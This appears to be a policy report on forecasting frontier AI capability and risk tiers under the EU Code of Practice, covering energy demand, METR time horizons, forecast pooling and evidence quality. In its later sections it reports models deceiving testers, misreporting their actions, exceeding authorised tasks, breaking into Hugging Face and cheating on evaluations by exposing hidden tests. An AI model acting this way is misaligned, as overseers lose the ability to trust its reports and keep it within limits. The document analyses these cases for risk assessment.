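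Efficiency gains make total energy use even harder to predict. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but also that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If every kind of task became ten times more efficient, but 1% of simple text requests were replaced by agent tasks that need 1,000 times the energy, the average energy per request would still rise by about 10%.

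Global totals provide very little information about any one model. The 100-day run in the example would use 2.4 TWh, half a percent of what data centres consumed in 2025. A developer could double the size of its largest run without any visible effect on the total. A rise in the total would also not show whether the extra electricity went into a more capable model, experiments, or wider use of an old model.

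### Strain on power grids

Data centres can harm a grid by needing more power than local plants and lines can supply, or by changing their demand very quickly. The IEA reports repeated swings in server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, as chips start and stop together. Batteries can smooth these swings, but without them the grid has to absorb the change.

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compares areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large language models, to estimate the damage data centres cause. Near the data centres, it found 0.5 to 1 additional outages a year and hundreds of gigawatt-hours of extra fossil generation. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the worst-affected zone of PJM, the grid that serves parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The effect on power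 quality was reversed at data centres with their own generators.

The study's timing is uncertain because developers rarely disclose when or where they train. The researchers relied mainly on release dates and had verified training information for only four models. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. Training the largest version of Llama 2, one of the models, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP (70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens). At the efficiency of the one-gigawatt example, that would use 1.3 GWh. Older chips would have needed more, and the study also covers the electricity for using the models, but it probably attributes some of the general growth of data centres to particular releases.

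The evidence on prices is mixed too. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that blamed data centres for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest in early 2026. Some observers blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts instead. Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set prices, had a much smaller increase. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in the US states with the most data centres often rose less than the national average.

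On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data centre connections to the state's main grid until regulators had audited the projects (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first batch of applicants. Up to 300 projects faced an audit (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). Abbott later also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*).

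The pause is strong evidence that a government feared for its grid, but no blackout had prompted it. The regulators were reacting to the same inflated queue of 474 GW, and they had little other data. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of the 377 data centre companies they had asked about power and water use replied. The original order also exempted sites that generate all their own power, which protects the grid but could encourage more gas turbines like those at Colossus 1. Nitrogen dioxide levels in neighbourhoods near that site spiked after xAI installed the turbines.

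### Is energy demand a systemic risk?

The European Commission's final text of the Code lists the environment and critical infrastructure among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. The environment was added after the draft of March 2025. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, criticizes that draft for leaving it out. But the Code counts such a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

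*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that environmental harm counts as a systemic risk. Larger models typically need more computing power, and models that reason at length use still more energy, so the most advanced models cause a disproportionate share of the harm. That harm reaches every member state, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. CDT's broader argument about fundamental rights would also support including environmental harm. CDT thinks regulators should consider the scale of a leading model's impact, since the Act recognises that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

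The argument against is that a model's effect on the power grid depends on how much electricity it uses, not on what it can do. A failed training run uses as much electricity as a successful one of the same size. An old chatbot with a billion users can easily use more than a frontier model restricted to a hundred vetted companies. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 in many ways and very likely took less compute to train. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter also wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

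The narrow reading is more convincing on the current wording. Large models do use more energy, but that makes the harm specific to their size and popularity. Energy demand shares other characteristics with systemic risks, such as growth with reach and effects that are hard to reverse, but the Code counts these only as contributing characteristics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* recommends that legislators drop the restriction to the most advanced models, which would make its case much stronger.

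The size of the harm doesn't settle whether energy demand is a systemic risk. The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That share is small, but the total is very large, and local effects can be serious. If a signatory decided that energy demand was a systemic risk, it could set a limit in megawatt-hours or tonnes of carbon dioxide, because the Code requires capability tiers only for the four specified risks.

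A second environmental pathway fits the legal definition better. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, notes that companies often deploy AI to change industrial processes and people's behaviour. If a model were good enough to make oil fields much cheaper to find, the extra emissions would depend directly on what it could do. But this pathway is much harder to quantify. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, write that the effects of running AI systems are usually the easiest to analyse, while understanding of the effects of using them is at an early stage.

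A signatory that leaves energy demand off its list of systemic risks may still need energy forecasts for its cyber scenarios. In the blackout pathway, a gang that disconnects one distributor's lines does more damage if data centres have used up the region's spare capacity, because the operator has less power to reroute. To estimate that damage, the signatory needs the reserve margin of a particular grid in a particular winter.

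## Turning trends into forecasts of capability and risk tiers

Computing power, training methods and electricity are inputs to AI development, but risk tiers mostly describe what a model can do. A developer can estimate when its models will reach the next tier by working forwards from the inputs or by extending the trend in capability directly. The second method takes fewer steps, and outsiders can more easily check how its forecasts turned out.

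### From compute to a tier

A forecaster who starts from the inputs multiplies compute by efficiency to get effective compute, and uses that to estimate how well a model will do on tests. The forecaster then judges whether those results would put the model in the next tier.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. The main uncertainty is the efficiency gain. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of sixfold a year would raise annual growth in effective compute to 30-fold, and Scher's median of 16-fold would raise it to 80-fold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, suggests running light evaluations each time effective compute doubles. That would be about every three months at 15-fold annual growth and about every two months at 80-fold.

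Scaling laws help with the next step. Researchers train a series of small models, measure how badly each predicts text, and fit a curve that usually has this form:

prediction error = E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are fitted constants. If a is 0.05, a 15-fold increase in C cuts the removable part of the error by about 13%. Such curves have often held over several orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer can predict a large model's error fairly well before training it.

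But an attacker needs working attack code, and a small improvement in predicting text could make a model much better at writing it or hardly better at all. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, with slow gains at the bottom, fast ones in the middle and slow ones again near 100%. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks. With a moderately steep curve, 15 times as much effective compute would raise its score to 39%. The score would be 26% if the curve were a third less steep, and 54% if it were a third steeper. While most models are still near the bottom of the curve, a forecaster has little data for estimating how steep it is. Post-training adds more uncertainty, as GPT-5 shows.

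Inferring a risk tier from a benchmark score is weaker still. METR's template warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. One of its example tiers is a model that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon. To make this measurable, the template presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had taken precautions because they couldn't rule out that their models gave this much help. Better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, can override the presumption.

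The trial by Hong and colleagues let beginners use models including Claude Opus 4, but did not settle whether such models help at all. A forecaster could therefore predict exactly when another model will match Claude Opus 4's benchmark scores and still not know when beginners will get significant help with a weapon.

### Extending the trend in capability

Direct extrapolation extends a line through past measurements of capability, without using compute or efficiency. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

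In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The doubling time of the best models' time horizons depended heavily on the period: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the doubling time is d days, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR put at 320 minutes.

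| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Tasks of a working week (40 hours) | Tasks of a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | August 2026 | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | June 2027 | July 2028 |

The dates for a working week span 10 months, and those for a working month span 17 months. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. On the 131-day trend, models would reach a working week in July 2026 starting from the top of that interval, or in April 2027 starting from the bottom.

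*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the 89-day trend, which many forecasters would choose because it reflects current methods. METR's method assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian's re-analysis dropped this assumption and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at about 5, so the trends since 2023 and 2024 both include this easier range.

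A forecaster can avoid this problem by using only models with time horizons above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. At that rate, the time horizon doubles every 113 days and grows about ninefold in a year. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence for a forecast, but they suggest that growth on longer tasks was slower than the 89-day trend and faster than the 196-day one.

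The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If experts need half as long as METR estimates, the time horizon on such tasks is also half as long, and every date in the table becomes one doubling time later.

Forecasts of inputs can still give some warning of when the trend might change. If compute growth slowed to 3.6-fold a year once training runs stopped getting longer, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If time horizons depend only on effective compute, their doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 149.

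A trend measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. According to a note on the limits of time horizons by METR (2026), models have similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. At one doubling every 131 days, a gap of that size takes about two years to close. An AI agent might therefore write attack code for an electricity distributor's software long before it could operate the control-room screens. On some sets of tasks, a task's length doesn't predict success at all. OpenAI found that in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, a job's price, which is a rough guide to the hours it takes, had no relation to whether a model could do it.

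### When models outgrow the test

In September 2026, METR's online chart still carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that this is because only five of the 228 tasks took that long. Above 16 hours, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a few results, and one lucky success can move the estimate by hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in this range, and METR doesn't give precise estimates there. The January test therefore couldn't measure the time horizons of a working week and a working month in the table, the forecasts a developer would most like to check.

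METR released a new version in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

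One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, for example by running tests that a program either passes or fails. A research direction, however, may take months to prove wrong.

In the blackout pathway, attack code is easy to check because it either opens the system or doesn't, so forecasts from benchmark trends should be relatively accurate for that step. Moving through a distributor's network without alarming the staff takes more judgement, and the attackers may not learn which action gave them away. A developer has good reason to assume slower, but not zero, progress on this second step.

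### How forecasts have fared

The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

Such a revision can change when a developer expects to reach a tier. Suppose a developer's best model succeeds at three-hour cyber tasks half the time. METR's template has an example tier at eight hours, which is 1.4 doublings away. The developer would expect to reach that tier in 11 months if the doubling time is eight months, but in under seven if it is 4.7 months. If it had planned its safeguards around the first estimate, it would have more than four months less to prepare them than it expected.

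METR's general trends were also too slow at first. Extending the 89-day trend from Opus 4.5 to early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, gives a time horizon of about 9.4 hours. The slower trends give 7.8 and 6.9 hours, while METR measured about 12 hours. The gap is weak evidence against any of the trends, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone extended to 12 hours.

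On 7 April, before METR had published a result for Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted that the model would have a time horizon of 16 hours. For 14 recent models, Donahue found a close fit between time horizons and scores that combine many benchmarks, so he based the prediction on Mythos's combined score. METR's result was consistent with the prediction, but its test could no longer distinguish 16 hours from something much longer, so it could hardly have refuted the prediction unless Mythos had done badly.

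Forecasters have also misjudged how much AI speeds up AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

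*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders who extend a trend using only public models will lag by however long companies keep their best models unreleased.

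The METR report has serious limits as evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of what METR found most useful for its conclusions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

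Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the popular forecasts instead overestimate progress. He cites data on OpenAI staff's use of AI at work, in which the length of real tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. It also fell well short of the projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Zvi, citing the Anthropic report, considers progress several months ahead of that scenario.

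Both can be right, because Naam looks at the work that people hand over to models at OpenAI, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about how fast the company's models improve on well-defined tasks. Naam's data are more relevant to pathways that involve messy work over several weeks, and less relevant to a gang that can run an automated attack hundreds of times and needs only one success. His title overstates his case, because METR's chart measures performance on a set of tasks, and slower progress in an office doesn't make that measurement wrong.

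Most of these forecasts of test results were too low, while forecasts of practical effects have been both too high and too low. The experts who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected AI to help beginners far more than it did. A developer therefore can't correct for past errors by making every forecast date earlier.

### What Measure 1.1 requires

Signatories to the Code must make forecasts of this kind. Measure 1.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate in the Framework when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a date range or a probability distribution, and the signatory must justify it and state the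 underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

Under the measure, the signatory estimates when it will "have" such a model, which may be months before customers can use it. A forecast of release dates would therefore estimate the wrong date. Models can also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

In METR's template, an entry has blanks for the months by which the developer sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier, followed by a justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. METR says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

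The invented developer could fill in the cyber entry like this:

- 10% chance within 3 months, if AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress;
- 50% chance within 7 months, if the length of cyber tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months;
- 90% chance within 18 months, if progress slows or the model does worse on new tests than on familiar ones.

The earliest date matters most for planning, because some safeguards have to be ready before the model exists. Before a developer builds a model in the cyber tier, the template requires security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. If that upgrade takes nine months and the developer starts today, there is a 10% chance that it reaches the tier at least six months before the upgrade is finished. On the median forecast, it reaches the tier two months before. The developer can hire more security staff or agree in advance to delay the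 model, but it can only make that choice in time if the forecast includes the early dates.

A single date, or a phrase such as "within the next few years", would hide this problem. A range can also be too wide to be useful. "Between 3 and 60 months" would almost never be wrong, but it wouldn't tell anyone when to start the upgrade. The AI Office needs the justification to distinguish real uncertainty from evasion. A good justification would include the doubling time, the current score and the reason for any departure from the trend, so that a reader could recalculate the dates when one of them changes.

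Outsiders may not see these estimates. Under METR's template, developers publish summaries of a framework only "as necessary", so a developer could give the AI Office a detailed timeline and leave it out of the public version. Outsiders would then find it hard to compare developers' forecasts or learn whose were accurate.

It can be difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer can't score its forecast properly if nobody can agree on whether that has happened. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after the METR report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The report gives a central estimate of twice the earlier pace but allows for as little as 1.3 times, and outsiders can't check either figure because of the redactions.

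### Pooling developers' forecasts

Measure 1.1 also lets signatories take account of forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. The Signatory Taskforce is the obvious place to organise this. According to the European Commission, the signatories set it up to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. The Taskforce discussed pooling anonymised forecasts on 27 March 2026. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with monitoring after release, rivals' releases and copyright, and the summary in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no decision on forecasts.

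Pooling forecasts through a trusted third party is attractive because each developer has private information about its next model that it would rather not show competitors. If the third party returned only the combined result, each developer could learn whether its own expectations were unusual. The quality of that result would depend on how the pooling was designed.

Developers define their own tiers, so a question about "your next cyber tier" would combine answers about different events. A shared question has to specify the tests, the success rate, the number of attempts, the budget per attempt and whether unreleased models count. METR's example tier for AI research shows how much the wording matters. A model reaches it by accelerating the work of machine learning researchers more than twofold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster,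 which would put it far above the threshold, though METR considered those polls very weak evidence. If the tier instead measured how much AI had accelerated the company's overall progress, METR's central estimates would put the figure at about 1.8 times, just below the threshold.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly surveys. A survey every three months would keep the change below one doubling, and a short list of questions would make that practical. The organisers should also repeat some questions unchanged, because otherwise a change in the answers could come from the new wording rather than a shift in expectations.

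How to combine the answers depends on what the result is for. Suppose five developers each put their chance of reaching a tier within six months at 20%. The average is 20%, but the chance that at least one of them gets there is 67% if their progress is independent (1 − 0.8^5). The actual chance would be lower, because the same discoveries and chip shortages affect them all. For the blackout pathway, the first developer to reach the tier matters most, because its model is the first that a gang could misuse or steal.

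A pooled median can also mislead the leading developer. If the leader expects to reach a tier in four months and its rivals expect to need twelve, the median will be close to twelve. The leader could cite that figure as an industry consensus and put off its safeguards. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory estimates when it will itself have such a model, so pooled forecasts can inform that estimate but shouldn't replace it.

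Developers have reasons to bias their forecasts in either direction. Predicting that a capability will arrive late postpones expensive safeguards, and predicting that it will arrive early may impress investors. One partial remedy is to score past forecasts with a rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that believes the chance is 30% and says so expects an average penalty of 0.21. If it says 10%, it expects 0.25. That difference is a small incentive compared with the cost of a security upgrade, so scoring helps mainly if a bad record damages a developer's reputation.

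Full anonymity would prevent even that. The third party could give each developer a permanent code name, keep the scores and publish the range of accuracy without names. With only a few companies at the frontier, a remark about a new training method could identify its author, so the third party would also have to be careful with written justifications.

Developers will be more candid if a wrong forecast isn't treated as a breach. In a recital to the Code, signatories recognise that what they tell the AI Office about future developments is subject to change. But the AI Office also has legal powers to challenge information it doubts. It sent its first formal information requests to general-purpose AI providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), and a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks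 a fine. It would be sensible to treat an honest mistake as a reason to update the forecast, and to investigate when a developer's internal estimates differ from the ones it submitted.

Pooling could also weaken safety if a developer used a forecast that several rivals will soon reach a tier to argue that its own restraint is pointless. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office addressed a related argument in July, saying that signatories could invoke a competitor's unsafe release only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A forecast of an unsafe release is weaker grounds than an actual one, so it shouldn't meet that standard.

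## What outside evidence cannot show without testing the model

Compute forecasts, rival models and laboratory trials provide evidence about groups of models or people, but a developer has to decide whether to release one particular model. Such evidence is least reliable for predicting that model's propensities and safeguards, which depend on how the developer trained and protected it and can change between versions.

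### From a class of models to one model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks.

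Outside evidence could have predicted some of this. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that a major improvement in working without human help was expected, and this improvement fitted the general trend in capability. The misbehaviour also had precedents. In June, METR (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A careful reviewer in August would have made deception and overreach high priorities for testing.

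The same reviewer could not have known that GPT-6.1 Astra would be worse in these respects than a model released weeks earlier. OpenAI might have used the summer's incidents to train a model that kept to its limits, or training a model to finish difficult tasks might have made it more likely to ignore those limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. But even with all the training records, OpenAI hasn't established the cause of the regression and plans to investigate it, so outsiders could hardly have forecast it. Rai and Digital Trends give no test scores, so their readers can't judge how large the regression was.

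Safeguards raise the same problem. Suppose the safeguards of 20 comparable models let through half of all harmful requests on average, but the share ranges from 5% to 95% across models. In the invented blackout example, expected harm would be EUR 10 million a year at the average, EUR 1 million at the low end and EUR 19 million at the high end. Data on another hundred models would make the average more precise but would hardly narrow the range for the next model. A few days of trying to break that model's safeguards could narrow it a lot.

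The Code's exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models are vulnerable to this kind of error. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not have qualified, because it was more capable than its predecessor. But under the European Commission's final text, the exemption partly requires that there be no "known" difference in propensities or safeguards, and a developer that has barely tested for such differences will know of few. The December 2024 draft was stricter, requiring similar models to match so closely in design, training, capabilities, safeguards and use that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. That definition still relied on what researchers expected before anyone had tested the model.

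If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. OpenAI published the documentation for GPT-5.6 in July and launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so six months could cover most of a model's time as the company's best.

### Sources that share the same data

When one source can't settle a question, a second that agrees with it may help. How much it helps depends on whether it could have been wrong when the first was right.

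The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one converts its probability into odds and multiplies by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that within a year a rival will have a model that can attack industrial control software. A forecast with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent forecast of the same strength raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second forecast only repeats the data behind the first, its ratio is 1 once the first is known, and the probability stays at 25%. In many cases, the second forecast adds some new data. If its ratio is 1.5 given the first, the probability rises to 33%.

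The articles on GPT-6.1 Astra by Gangwar, Rai and Digital Trends all rely on the same report in *The Wall Street Journal*, and the account of the tests comes from OpenAI. Someone who counted the three articles as three confirmations would be far too confident about the details.

Forecasts overlap less obviously. The two model counts both draw on Epoch AI's database, and several predictions by different people rely on METR's time horizons. The European Commission's December draft set a target of two forms of evidence, but meeting it would not have ruled out this overlap, because a market analysis and a trend forecast would have counted as two forms even if both came from one benchmark index.

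Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average is as accurate as this number of independent forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. If each forecast of a date has a standard error of six months, their average has a standard error of about 4.7 months, compared with three months if they were independent. At this correlation, even a thousand forecasts would carry no more information than two independent ones.

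Nobody can measure r precisely for a handful of AI forecasts, but a developer can trace each forecast back to its original data and ask whether an error there would make the others wrong too. Forecasts that would share an error in this way belong in one group, which should get only slightly more weight than its best forecast would get alone.

### Pathways nobody has described

A literature review can only find pathways that somebody has written about, and a forecast can only extend trends in things that somebody has measured. Lists of known risks reduce the chance of forgetting one, but Ziosi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness.

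A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from process engineering, is one way to go beyond a list. Engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended feature of a process, then look for the causes and consequences of each deviation. In a safety test, the intended features might be that agents have no internet access and that each works alone. The deviations would be less isolation and more contact between agents than intended. Together these come close to what happened at Hugging Face, though the right features are much easier to choose in hindsight. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that such methods were developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and may not work well for models that people use for almost anything.

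Open-ended testing can reveal behaviour that isn't on any list. Vanschoren notes that fixed benchmarks may miss harmful interactions that nobody foresaw. Measure 3.2 of the Code therefore requires signatories to include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. The December draft also proposed that larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, but the final text has no such figure.

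Rare, extreme events are harder still, because most samples don't contain any. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 incidents cost EUR 1 million and one costs EUR 10 billion. The true average is about EUR 11 million per incident. But a database of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing only the small ones. An analyst using that database would estimate an average of EUR 1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure, and couldn't detect the error from the data.

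A history without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a type of catastrophe hasn't happened in ten years, and its yearly chance is constant, the upper limit on that chance is still 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without such a catastrophe. And the chance isn't constant, because the models keep changing.

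Tests have an advantage over outside evidence because a developer can repeat them. If a model causes no serious failure in 3,000 realistic sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such sessions is below about one in 1,000. But if customers run a million sessions a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day, and real sessions may differ from the test ones. Neither tests nor outside evidence can show that an extreme event is sufficiently unlikely when a single one would be unacceptable.

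Planners for climate change and natural disasters sometimes handle uncertainty about the future through robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and favour one that does tolerably well across them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. Ziosi and colleagues find that such techniques are largely untested for the most advanced AI. The approach is still worth trying for decisions that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters.

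### Choosing which sources to cite

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from reassuring evidence, and it usually chooses which sources to cite. Its selection can mislead even if every source is accurate.

A reassuring study is weaker evidence of safety if the developer selected it from several. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of being reassuring if the type of model is safe and a 20% chance if it is dangerous. A single reassuring study then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. Now suppose the developer looked at five independent studies and cited one that was reassuring. The chance of finding at least one among five is 99% if the models are safe (1 − 0.4^5) and 67% if they are dangerous (1 − 0.8^5), so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the cited study alone, so they need to know how many studies the developer considered.

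The Code guards against selective reporting better for tests than for outside evidence. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must include all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from showing only flattering samples. The measure also requires a description of the results of risk identification and analysis, but it does not require signatories to list the outside sources they found and left out.

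The remedy takes little work. The developer can set its search rules in advance, as in a systematic review, and list every source that met them, including those it found unconvincing. Someone who gains nothing from the release should repeat part of the search. These steps won't reveal unpublished findings, but they make it much harder to leave out an inconvenient published one unnoticed.

### When the test is what fails

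Testing the model does not always make up for weak outside evidence, because tests can fail too. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

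The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

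Outside evidence helps show which figures are doubtful. Extending METR's earlier trends from Claude Opus 4.5 to late June 2026 gives about 11, 17 or 28 hours, depending on the period used to fit the trend. Even on the fastest trend, models would not reach the highest figure, 270 hours, until about April 2027, so that figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol almost ten months ahead of the trend. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is also a little surprising. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Opus 4.6 was almost five months old by then, and one might expect a new flagship OpenAI model to beat it.

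METR used outside evidence in much the same way. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with this, placing the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the two judgements are not independent, because both relied on OpenAI's data.

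OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

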